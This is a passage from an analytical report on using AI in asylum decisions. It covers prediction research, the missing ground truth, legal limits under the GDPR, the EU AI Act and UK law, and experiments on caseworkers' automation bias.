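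Other researchers have used the text of decisions, such as the 59,112 Canadian decisions from 1996 to 2022 covered by the AsyLex project. Predicting an outcome from a written decision is easier than predicting it from a real claim, because the decision's author already knows the outcome and may describe the facts in a way that supports it. Kinchin cites a Council of Europe body that made a similar criticism of a program that predicted human rights judgments. The program matched groups of words to decisions that judges had already written up. This didn't show that it could predict an outcome from an applicant's raw account, which is all a caseworker has.

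Kinchin also looked at how researchers chose the facts to feed into their programs. None explicitly started from the legal definition of a refugee. A Danish team included whether the person had first applied for asylum in another country, which is not a ground for refusal under the Refugee Convention. This is harmless in a study of how officials behave, but a system that recommended decisions could count the earlier application against people as if the law required it.

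### The missing answer key

Asylum decisions lack a "ground truth", a set of answers known to be right, against which developers can check a system. Developers of software that finds tumours in scans can use biopsies for this. Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) presents the lack of a ground truth as the fundamental problem, arguing that officials' decisions are too arbitrary to serve as the correct answers.

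Making officials less arbitrary wouldn't solve this problem. If Halima gets protection, nobody learns what would have happened to her in Darfur. If she is refused, the authority may return her, but governments rarely track what happens to people after that. In *Refugee Roulette*, Schrag and his colleagues mention a man who had survived torture and whose claim failed at every level. His judge had the lowest grant rate in her court. After his forced return to Africa, somebody nearly murdered him again. Schrag knew the story because he had written a book with the man.

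Systematic follow-up would help, but it would miss many of the people who matter most, because someone who is dead, in prison or in hiding won't answer a survey. A visit from a foreign researcher could also put a returned person in danger. A person who is alive and well a year later may have faced a real risk and been lucky.

Without such a record, developers have only the decisions, and these change for reasons unrelated to the danger applicants face. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) shows that the US grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, continuing a decline that began under President Biden. The danger is unlikely to have halved in a year. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) lists a Bloomberg Law report that the government pushed new immigration judges towards denials during their training. A system trained on 2024 decisions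 and one trained on 2026 decisions could give the same person opposite answers.

Some refusals in the data involve no judgment about danger. When Syrians withdrew their applications after the fall of the Assad government, some countries recorded this as a negative decision, according to the EUAA. Other refusals are overturned on appeal. Eurostat's *Asylum decisions down by 18% in 2025* (2026) gives a recognition rate of 39% for first decisions in the EU and 21% for final decisions after an appeal or review. For Syrians, the rate for final decisions was 67%. A developer could correct the labels for people who won their appeals, but not for those who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

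A system that decided claims would produce its own future training data. If it refused too many people from one country, those refusals would make the next version more likely to refuse other people from that country. Kinchin compares this with a British visa program that gave some nationalities higher risk scores, which exposed them to more scrutiny. Critics said that past refusals contributed to new ones, and the government abandoned the program in 2020.

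The best substitute would probably be a set of cases that several experienced judges had each decided independently after a full hearing. Developers could test a system on the cases where the judges agreed. A good score would show that the system matched careful judges on fairly clear claims, which is more than any current accuracy figure shows, but it would not show that the judges were right about the danger applicants faced.

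### One person's risk

A person can qualify for asylum even if they would probably not be persecuted in future. British law requires a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution and Canadian law a "serious possibility", both well below an even chance. A program that predicts the most likely outcome is therefore unsuitable. If each of 100 applicants had a 10% chance of persecution, the program would predict "safe" for all of them and be right in about 90 cases, but the other ten or so applicants would be persecuted.

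A better program would report the probability itself, but the probability depends on which group the program puts the person in. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people from Halima's district would be persecuted if they returned, an average risk of 10%. Militiamen have threatened 50 of the 1,000 by name, and 40 of those 50 would be persecuted. The risk is therefore 80% for people who were threatened and about 6% (60 ÷ 950) for everyone else. If the program only has data on the district, it gives Halima a 10% risk whether or not she was threatened.

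Adding details about an applicant makes the group of similar earlier cases more relevant but smaller. There may be only 20 cases like hers, or none. Even if researchers knew what had happened to all 20 people and the true risk was 10%, there would be a 12% chance that none of them had come to harm (0.9^20). The program could then wrongly estimate that there was no risk. Kinchin notes that common types of case also dominate training, so the program neglects unusual ones, such as a threat to one family in an otherwise peaceful region.

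The Verfassungsblog article argues that current AI is bad at judging individual outcomes with a low probability, and that large language models may never be suited to assessing "real risk". "Never" seems too strong, since weather forecasters do well with low probabilities. But forecasters can check their estimates. If they give a 10% chance of rain on 100 days, they can count how many were wet. An asylum authority can't make such a count, so it could not confirm that a system's estimates were excellent even if they were.

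EU law already uses group statistics to determine how quickly officials examine a claim, but not to decide it. Applicants from countries with an EU-wide recognition rate of 20% or lower go into an accelerated procedure. The first list covers 118 countries, which together accounted for 55% of applicants in 2025, according to ECRE's *Asylum statistics and the need for protection in Europe* (2026). The distinction matters because at a rate of 20%, one decision in five still grants protection.

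Showing officials how uncertain a prediction is might make them more careful, but Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) argue that this would help applicants only if the law resolved doubt in their favour. In Canada, according to an openDemocracy article, applicants must prove each of their assertions, and a decision-maker who is unsure about one will reject it. A program that correctly reported 60% confidence in a prediction could therefore lead to more wrongful refusals.

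### Fear, questions and explanations

Amoroso's main objection is that a refugee must have a "well-founded fear", and a system can't assess fear. He reads the definition of a refugee as having an objective part, the danger, and a subjective part, the person's state of mind. If the evidence is patchy, an interviewer can see that the applicant is afraid and infer a danger that the documents don't show. He concludes that the interviewer and the applicant need to meet.

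This objection depends on a disputed reading of the law. Some scholars deny that the refugee definition has a subjective part, and a Canadian court observed that the definition was not designed to exclude "brave or simply stupid persons". In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?* (2022), Kinchin and Mougouei proposed removing subjective fear from the assessment. Visible fear is also poor evidence. Amoroso himself cites a court's warning to treat demeanour with great caution, and notes that trauma can affect how people recall and describe events. A calm applicant may do worse with an interviewer who looks for fear than with a program that ignores it.

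The stronger argument for a meeting is that the applicant can explain apparent problems in the file. When Halima's file seemed to contain two dates for her brother's death, someone needed to find out whether "Ramadan" was his name. A program that only scores a finished file can't do that. A language model can ask follow-up questions, so a later system might conduct the interview itself. Researchers would then have to find out whether it asks the right questions and whether people will tell a machine about a rape, though some might find that easier than telling an official.

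Kinchin bases a broader argument about reasoning on the work of Hilary Evans Cameron, who describes asylum decisions as abductive, meaning that the official compares possible explanations of the evidence and picks the best. Most prediction programs work inductively, by generalising from past cases. Amoroso calls the output of AI abductive too, so the label alone does little to distinguish an official's reasoning from a system's. It matters more whether a system takes account of the explanation that favours the applicant. Random forests don't generate explanations. Current language models can list several plausible ones but may still choose badly between them.

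Human officials often fail this test as well. Evans Cameron argues that many start from an unspoken theory that the applicant is an economic migrant who is lying. Nobody puts that theory to the applicant, so she can't answer it. The Verfassungsblog article suggests that software could present an explanation for each possible outcome before the official decides, which would at least make that theory explicit.

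### The cost of a wrong refusal

A wrongly granted claim lets someone stay who had no right to. A wrong refusal can lead to torture or death. One way to take account of this is to refuse only when:

chance of persecution × harm of a wrong refusal < chance of no persecution × harm of a wrong grant

If a wrong refusal is 20 times as bad as a wrong grant, the authority should refuse only when the chance of persecution is below about 5% (1 ÷ 21). If it is five times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 17%. The ratio is a moral and political choice, so a system can't learn it from training data. A developer who sets a cut-off for refusals makes that choice, perhaps without noticing.

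Amoroso goes further and says that even a small percentage of errors is unacceptable when a system's decisions affect people's lives. But caseworkers also make errors, so that standard would rule them out too. If a system could be shown to return fewer people to danger than officials do, rejecting it on principle would lead to more deaths. A better objection is that nobody can yet show that a system does this.

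In *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era*, Forster (2022) wrote that programmers could not reliably code the complex legal tests for refugee status. She recalled a 1986 attempt to turn British nationality law into a computer program, which was hindered by vague phrases such as "good character". Language models have reduced that difficulty because they can apply vague phrases to a text. But they can also write a fluent refusal letter for almost any outcome, and the reasons in the letter may not be what led the model to its answer.

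Officials give misleading reasons too, and may not know why they disbelieved someone. But a judge can question an official, and a manager can retrain or dismiss one. An authority could accept responsibility for a system's decisions as an institution, and governments already do this for automated tax assessments. Many people would still think it wrong to send someone back to a possible death when no person had considered her account. That is a moral conviction, and a lower error rate would not refute it. (The law also limits fully automated decisions, whatever their accuracy.)

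The objections therefore call for different responses:

| Objection | Could a better model answer it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows too little about unusual cases | Partly | More cases, which may not exist |
| It can't ask for an explanation | Probably | Trials with real interviews |
| It learns to copy officials | No | A record of what happened to people after return |
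| It gives reasons that may not be the real ones | Perhaps | A way to check how the model reached its answer |
| Someone must choose how much risk is acceptable | No | A decision by lawmakers or courts |
| A person should hear the claim and answer for the result | No | A change in what people regard as just |

### Automating only the grants

One possible compromise is to let a system grant protection but never refuse it. The system could then not directly send anyone back to danger, and caseworkers could spend more time on harder claims. The nearest examples are visa systems. Kinchin reports that since 2018 Canada has sorted temporary visa applications with software that can pass the simplest ones without further human involvement, but only an officer can refuse an application. Australia also grants some straightforward visas automatically. Neither country is reported to do this for asylum,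 and Canada's system excludes asylum claims.

Visa criteria are much simpler than asylum criteria. An official can count a previous visit without incident in a tourist's favour, but can learn almost nothing from one about persecution. An automated asylum system would have to rely mainly on nationality, ethnic group and home region, since it can check few other facts without an interview. In May 2026, 88% of Malians who received a first decision got protection, according to the EUAA, so the system might simply approve Malians. Most of the positive decisions granted subsidiary protection, a lesser status than refugee, so the system might also give it to people who would have qualified as refugees after an interview.

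People left out of the automatic grants could be worse off than before. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants deserve protection and the system correctly approves 700 of them. Of the 300 who go to a caseworker, only 100 deserve it. A caseworker who used to see four deserving applicants in every five would now see one in three. They may become more suspicious of everyone they see, including Halima, whose only disadvantage was an unusual case. Hiding the system's result wouldn't help, because the caseworker would know that easy cases no longer arrive.

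Automatic grants also create a security problem. The Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed war crimes or other serious crimes, but a militiaman may come from the same town as his victims and speak the same dialect. Smugglers would soon learn which answers lead to approval and sell them. Interviews don't catch everyone either. In Germany, a far-right extremist passed himself off as a Syrian. That was one official's mistake about one man, but applicants could keep using a script that worked on an automated system until somebody noticed.

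An authority could reduce these risks by verifying identity first, running security checks, and interviewing a random sample of the people whom the system would approve. But each safeguard uses some of the time that automation saves. If the criteria are simple enough, the authority may not need AI. In 2022, for example, the EU gave group-wide temporary protection to people fleeing Ukraine, under a published rule that anyone could challenge.

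## What human involvement does the law require?

In the EU and the UK, software may help prepare an asylum decision, but a person generally has to make it. The law is much vaguer about how much that person must do. Under EU data protection law, the test is whether a human really made the decision, whereas the EU AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, so a tool can fall under one law but not the other.

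### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to asylum authorities as well as companies. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects, as a refusal of asylum does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated*, describes this as a general ban, which reflects a fear that officials would otherwise give up responsibility for their decisions.

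The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Only a law is a realistic basis for automating asylum decisions, because no contract is involved and Halima could hardly feel free to refuse consent to the authority that will decide her claim. Such a law would also have to meet a stricter test, because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on sensitive data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion and political opinion, which are also grounds for refugee status.

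Palmiotto reads Article 22 of the GDPR as covering favourable decisions too. The EU's parallel law on police data refers to "adverse" effects and the GDPR does not, which suggests that legislators meant the GDPR to cover both kinds of decision. A system that granted protection automatically and left refusals to caseworkers would therefore need a law to authorise it.

European data protection authorities consider a decision "solely" automated if it involves no meaningful human intervention. The person intervening must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. An official who signs whatever the system produces doesn't meet this standard. National courts and regulators have also examined staff training, reporting lines, chains of approval and internal policies.

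If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the authority has to tell the applicant about the automated decision and give her meaningful information about the logic behind it. She loses these specific rights if a caseworker took a meaningful part in the decision, though the rest of the GDPR still applies.

### When a score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice gave its first landmark ruling on Article 22 in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely she was to repay a loan. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, she could have been left without an explanation of her score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have made a decision.

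The Court closed the gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but thinks it will be harder to apply in other cases, because the evidence here showed that the lender's staff had no real discretion. She expects courts to look closely at what the system and the human each do.

SCHUFA was about credit, so applying it to asylum tools is a matter of argument.

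A dialect report is the closest match to SCHUFA's score. DIAS, the German asylum office's program, gives a probability for each dialect, much as SCHUFA gives a probability of repayment. On paper, caseworkers don't draw strongly on the report, because they have to raise a mismatch with the applicant. Their practice may differ, and figures on how often they reject the stated origin after a mismatch could show this. In the earlier worked example, DIAS contradicted the stated origin of 168 Arabic speakers, 44 of whom had lied. Caseworkers who judged every case correctly would reject the stated origin of those 44, about a quarter of the 168. If they rejected 90% of the 168, the software would in effect be deciding where people came from.

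A facial age estimate is also a single figure about a person. Suppose officers in an EU country met Yusuf for two minutes and treated him as an adult if the program estimated his age at 21 or over. The estimate would determine the result, even with an officer's name on the form. If two officers recorded their own views before seeing the estimate, and often departed from it, SCHUFA would probably not apply. UK courts may take account of SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the Court decided it after the UK left the EU.

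Article 22 is hardest to apply to a summary. A summary contains no score and proposes no outcome, so a caseworker who reads only the summary of Halima's interview still has to decide whether to grant asylum. A lawyer could argue that this isn't meaningful intervention, since the caseworker hasn't considered all the relevant data. A court might well reply that the decision was bad but not automated. The GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate seems a better basis for a complaint, because it applies regardless of how much the human did.

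### How the AI Act classifies asylum tools

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, and point 7 has four entries on migration, asylum and border control. They cover lie detectors and similar tools, systems that assess the risk a person poses, systems that help an authority examine a claim or the reliability of evidence, and systems that detect or identify people, except by checking travel documents. An authority may use a high-risk system if it meets the Act's requirements, but only where asylum and data protection law also allow that use.

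According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to review a system's output, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and such guidelines don't bind the courts. Under the GDPR, however, a caseworker's review might mean that Article 22 doesn't apply to the decision.

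Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The exemption can cover systems that only do narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting papers into fixed folders, or prepare for an assessment. It can also cover systems that only improve work a person has finished or check past decisions for unusual patterns. It never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or movements. Providers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies.

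The draft addresses interview translation directly. Translating a transcript counts as help with examining a claim, but the Commission would exempt it as preparatory. Quite small changes in function can remove the exemption:

| Material | Use the draft would exempt | Use the draft treats as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interview transcript | Translating it | Also advising on next steps or suggesting an outcome |
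| Applicant's account | Summarising it neutrally | Adding things she didn't say, judging her credibility or applying the legal test |
| Two statements | Showing word-for-word differences | Labelling a difference as a credibility concern |
| Phone data | Extracting all the location data without selecting any | Using it to check her route |
| Recorded speech | Transcribing it | Inferring her origin or whether she is lying |

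Czech law may permit a device to interpret live during the interview, and these examples don't show how to classify that use. An interpreting mistake affects the interviewer's next question as well as the record, so the task is harder to call preparatory.

The exemption for summaries seems too generous. The Act's preamble justifies exempting preparatory tasks on the ground that their possible impact on the later assessment is very low. But a summary that leaves out what the militiamen asked Halima's brother could lead to her being refused refugee status. Elsewhere, the Commission does not treat software as merely procedural if it labels material "useful" or "less useful". Any program that cuts 50 pages to one has to make that distinction, even if it shows no labels. The draft's examples of a summariser going too far include adding things the applicant did not say, but none involves an omission.

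Tools that would be exempt on their own can fall under the high-risk rules when combined. For example, one assistant might transcribe an interview, summarise it and flag contradictions. The Commission would treat the whole assistant as high-risk if its output can influence the substance of the decision. This stops a supplier from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless.

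### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard it or stop the system. The agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When the Act was still a draft, Westerling (2022), in *Technology-related Risks to the Right to Asylum*, observed that these measures demand a wide range of skills and that asylum caseworkers are unlikely to have a technical background. Article 14 sets no minimum time for examining a case.

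Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies, and a tool that summarises interviews never needed two people, so Johari reads too much into the waiver by treating it as evidence that legislators weakened human oversight for asylum in general. Halima's Eurodac scan probably didn't need the two-person check either, since she takes part knowingly and at close range.

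For most applicants, the Act's disclosure rules matter more. An authority that uses a high-risk system to help make a decision about someone will have to tell that person. If the decision rests on the system's output, the person can ask what role the system played. Neither rule covers systems exempt under Article 6(3). If the Commission keeps its draft examples, Halima will be entitled to know that software analysed her dialect, but not that software summarised her interview.

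### The rules until December 2027

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Systems that public authorities already use can have longer to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of August 2030 for these systems, and 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large databases, which include Eurodac. Germany has used DIAS since 2017, so it might not have to make the system comply until August 2030 unless the developers change the design significantly.

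Parts of the Act already apply, including its bans. Under the Commission's draft, a system may amount to illegal social scoring if it ranks migrants over time by their behaviour or personal data to produce a general trustworthiness score. The Act does not ban lie detectors as such, although the science behind them is weak.

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists transparency duties that the Omnibus did not postpone. One covers systems that interact directly with people, so applicants would have to be told if a chatbot was questioning them. This duty doesn't apply to a summarising tool, because the applicant never interacts with it.

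Johari argues that the delay doesn't change the duty of non-refoulement, and that authorities can't use the new date to justify unchecked tools. He is right about the legal principle, but the postponed articles would have required specific tests and records. The GDPR, for example, doesn't require an authority to check in advance whether a model's training data represents the languages and cultures of its applicants. Until the new rules apply, an applicant has to persuade a court that general principles require such a check.

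### The UK after the 2025 reform

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article generally banned solely automated decisions with significant effects, while the new ones generally allow them if the organisation tells the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and arranges human intervention on request. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data, and it would cover nearly every asylum claim. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

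The Home Office says that caseworkers decide every claim and must read the full transcript. If they do, Articles 22A to 22D don't apply to ACS. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* quotes a reply to an information request in which the department gave the same reason for not telling applicants about the tool.

The Home Office had used a similar defence for the visa risk-scoring program it abandoned in 2020, saying the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the program in court, but the department dropped it before a judge could hear the case, Palmiotto reports. The court therefore never ruled on that defence.

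Open Rights Group's document is the legal opinion it commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published in March 2026. They don't argue that ACS or APS decides claims. As they understand current practice, caseworkers use the tools as an aid and keep their own judgment. The barristers rely instead on older duties that apply to any official:

- **Inquiry.** The Home Office must find out how often the tools make mistakes, whether they worsen decisions or discriminate, and whether other methods would save as much time.
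- **Relevant evidence.** Caseworkers must consider the evidence themselves. It isn't enough that a program has processed it.
- **Fairness.** Applicants have a right to know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims and how, and to see the output. Keeping this from them is "likely to be unlawful".
- **Protection from torture.** Under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the state must rigorously assess the danger a person would face after removal. Leaving the decision to AI would breach this duty, but using AI as an aid need not, if there are proper safeguards.

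This is the opinion of lawyers instructed by a campaign group, and a court might disagree. Their point about relevant evidence also looks weaker than it did. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material, but the Home Office, in reply to an information request, and a minister, in a later answer to Parliament, have both said that caseworkers must. The barristers accept that no problem arises on this point if caseworkers do so, and the dispute is now about what caseworkers actually read.

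The fairness argument doesn't depend on how carefully the caseworker reads, because Halima could spot an omission in the summary that even a careful caseworker missed. The Home Office's best answer is probably that she can already correct the transcript, which remains the evidence. That answer works only if the transcript, not the summary, shapes the caseworker's view of her claim.

The British case *Bridges* (2020) suggests that a human check may not be enough to satisfy equality law. South Wales Police officers checked possible facial recognition matches before acting on them, but the Court of Appeal still found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The court noted that people make mistakes too. The barristers cite *Bridges* to argue that the Home Office must investigate whether ACS and APS work less well for some groups. They expect several of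 the legal questions they raise to reach the courts.

### Appealing without knowing about the tool

EU asylum law requires authorities to give reasons in fact and law when they refuse an application. The applicant's lawyer can see the information in the file on which the decision is based, and on appeal a court must examine the facts and the law afresh. But as Johari points out, the Asylum Procedures Regulation does not require authorities to disclose that they used AI or to verify its output.

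These rights work fairly well for a tool that produces evidence. If a caseworker disbelieves an applicant's nationality partly because of a dialect report, the reasons should mention the report, and her lawyer can ask for it and challenge its error rate. But a refusal based on a summary may not reveal that the caseworker used one. For example, if the letter says Halima gave two dates for her brother's death, the finding appears to come from her own words.

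Her lawyer could argue that the summary is part of the information on which the decision is based. The authority could reply that it was only a working aid and that the caseworker relied on the transcript. The lawyer can raise the issue only if they know that the summary exists.

The European Court of Human Rights has required asylum procedures to work in practice. In *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* (2011), it found that failings in the Greek procedure put an applicant at risk of removal without a serious examination of his claim, although Greece had not yet expelled him. In *De Souza Ribeiro v France* (2012), France had removed a man to Brazil within an hour of his application to a court, and the European Court held that a remedy must be available in practice as well as in law. Neither case involved AI, but Johari uses both to argue that an appeal gives little protection against an error in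 an undisclosed summary.

His argument is weaker when the court re-examines the whole claim. A judge who reads the full transcript can find the militiamen's question whether or not anyone mentions the summary. The appeal is a much weaker safeguard if Halima has no lawyer and the judge starts from the refusal letter. Even if she wins, the authority may never learn that its tool left out a decisive fact, so it has no reason to check other files.

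Data protection law offers a way to find out. A summary of Halima's interview is personal data about her, so she can ask for a copy and have inaccuracies corrected. In the UK, the Home Office can withhold data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers can't see how that would apply to a summary of what she said herself. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because an organisation normally has a month to answer such a request and an applicant in the UK usually has only 14 days to appeal.

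A lawyer who suspects that the authority used AI should therefore ask for any AI-generated material soon after the interview, without waiting for a refusal. The lawyer would not need to ask if the authority listed each AI tool it used in the file and attached the tool's output.

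## Does human oversight work when the system shapes the smaller decisions?

The evidence so far suggests that human oversight works only partly in these cases. The law requires a person with the authority and competence to change the result, but that person also has to notice a reason to change it. In experiments, many people adopt a wrong AI suggestion even on questions that people working alone usually get right. No published experiment of this kind appears to have tested asylum caseworkers. Software can also affect a claim long before the decision, through smaller choices that people don't think of as decisions.

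### Five reasonable choices

Suppose an authority uses several tools on Halima's claim. (The combination is invented.) Her file contains an Italian record that lists her as a citizen of Chad. When she registered, she said only that she had fled fighting.

| Choice | What happens | Why it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Which procedure the claim enters | Sorting software puts her on a fast track for disputed nationality, with a two-hour interview | Her records conflict |
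| Which questions the interviewer asks | A suggested list about Darfur's geography and her parents' papers takes up most of the two hours | Nationality is the point in dispute |
| Which facts lead the summary | The summary opens with nationality and gives her brother one line, "Armed men killed him" | Most of the transcript is about nationality |
| Which country report the caseworker opens | A search for armed men near her town finds a report on fighting that has since moved elsewhere | The report is recent and covers the right place |
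| Which inconsistency the software flags | She mentioned fighting at registration, but said in the interview that the men were after Zaghawa | The two statements do differ |

The caseworker accepts that Halima is Sudanese. But the general danger seems to have passed, and the ethnic motive looks like a late addition based on one sentence, so the caseworker refuses her both refugee status and subsidiary protection.

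In an ordinary three-hour interview, someone might have asked Halima what the men said to her brother before they shot him. She would have said they asked which ethnic group he belonged to. The summary would probably have opened with that, the caseworker would have looked up attacks on the Zaghawa, and she could have been granted refugee status.

A supervisor who checked the five choices one at a time could approve them all. Reading the full transcript would not have saved the claim either, because it lacked the answers to questions nobody had asked Halima. Somebody would have had to look at the claim as a whole, notice that the killing was barely explored, and call her back.

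Interviewers without software also follow hunches and run out of time, and a good list of questions could remind them to ask about motive. But a caseworker may not see a default as a choice. An interviewer who decides to spend two hours on nationality knows what she has given up, but she may not know if she is working through a list on a screen.

The Home Office's former visa tool did something similar to the first choice in the table. Palmiotto reports that its risk scores influenced how closely officers examined each applicant, even if the officers made every decision themselves. Westerling argues that officials tend to trust digital data too much, which can leave the applicant with more to prove. In the example, Halima spent most of an interview dealing with a database entry she had never seen.

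### When the suggestion is wrong

In the closest experiment, *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help Californians claim food benefits. They gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

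The suggestions helped on average. People working alone got 49% of the answers right, compared with 57% for those who saw the least accurate suggestions and 76% for those who saw the most accurate. The picture changes when the results are split by whether a particular suggestion was right. This table covers the 35 questions on which some participants saw a wrong one:

| Questions | Right answers, no suggestion | Right answers, correct suggestion | Right answers, wrong suggestion |
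|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

On the easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one took away about 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right more than 81% of the time to help on the easy questions (45 ÷ 55.7), but only about 17% of the time on the hard ones. These break-even points are rough, especially the first, which is based on four questions.

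If something similar holds in asylum work, a summary may do more harm than a search tool. Most caseworkers can understand an interview by reading it, so a wrong summary could replace a correct understanding. But they may know very little about a distant town, so even an imperfect search tool could improve on their guesses.

The participants were poor judges of their chatbot's accuracy, and their estimates had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference. The suggestions also had little effect on speed, as the median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

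The participants' situation differed from an asylum caseworker's: they could not look anything up, only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and no real client depended on their answers. A caseworker can check a summary against the transcript, but must first doubt it, and Gosciak and colleagues found little sign that people knew which suggestions to doubt.

Workload and effort probably make this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to attend to. It adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI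 help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A caseworker who has to search 50 pages to correct one line of a summary faces the same deterrent.

Distrusting the tool may not help much. In the hiring experiment *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people without AI advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, but people given biased advice closely followed it. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias.

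### Who resists bad advice

Other experiments found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks suited to their work, and the three studies that did find it under those conditions had only weak evidence. People may check more carefully when the task is part of their own work.

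Training or selection may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed a wrong AI recommendation about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the result doesn't show that a training course would halve the error rate in an asylum office. The Los Angeles caseworkers also deferred to bad suggestions, despite having four years' experience on average.

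People can also use advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe. In two experiments on predicting teachers' performance, participants did not generally follow a prediction that contradicted the other evidence. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a low prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* lists automation bias and selective use of advice as risks for civil servants, and calls for more research.

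Selective use would be hard to detect in an asylum office. A caseworker who suspects Halima might accept a flag against her and dismiss a dialect result in her favour. The records would show that the caseworker overrode the software half the time, which an authority could easily mistake for independent judgement.

Oversight also fails when people ignore good advice. Even when every suggestion from the chatbot was correct, the participants in Los Angeles got only 65% of the hard questions right, though they would have got 100% by following it every time.

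British caseworkers said that ACS summaries had not influenced them, but this is weak evidence because people are so bad at judging the help they get. To find out whether the summaries influence decisions, researchers would have to show some asylum caseworkers a flawed summary and others an accurate one of the same interview, then compare their decisions.

### Phone data in Berlin

Fieldwork in Germany offers the best evidence that caseworkers stay in charge. *Epistemic domination by data extraction* (Scheel, 2024) draws on two days of observation at a Berlin reception centre in late 2019 and 12 interviews with staff. The German asylum office, BAMF, was copying data from the phones of applicants who had no identity documents. Its software produced a report on the countries they had called, the languages they had used and where they had taken photographs. The caseworker could open the report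 only after a senior colleague qualified to be a judge agreed that no less intrusive method was available.

Scheel found that caseworkers decided for themselves how much weight to give the results, contrary to critics' claims that machines were taking over such decisions. They never used a function that guesses a person's country from the spelling of an Arabic name, because they thought it useless. One called the dialect software "a rough compass" and said it couldn't help tell whether someone came from the Syrian town of Daraa or from Jordan, just across the border. According to official figures, phone reports confirmed the claimed origin in about 30% of cases and disproved the claimed identity in about 2%.

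In one of those rare cases, a woman said she belonged to a persecuted Armenian minority in Turkmenistan and had never been to Armenia. The caseworker already doubted her. He asked her to switch off her phone, and when she took it out, he had it analysed. It contained more than 20 contacts in Armenia and none in Turkmenistan. He then brought in a Turkmen interpreter and questioned her about the country's presidents, capital and musical instruments. He confronted her with the contacts only towards the end. He refused her claim, and a court upheld the refusal.

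He may well have been right. Her husband came from Armenia, which could explain the contacts, and a member of an Armenian minority might not speak Turkmen. But she also couldn't say where the capital was, although she claimed to have lived there since birth. A person interpreted the software's result, tested it and wrote the reasons, so the software did not decide her claim.

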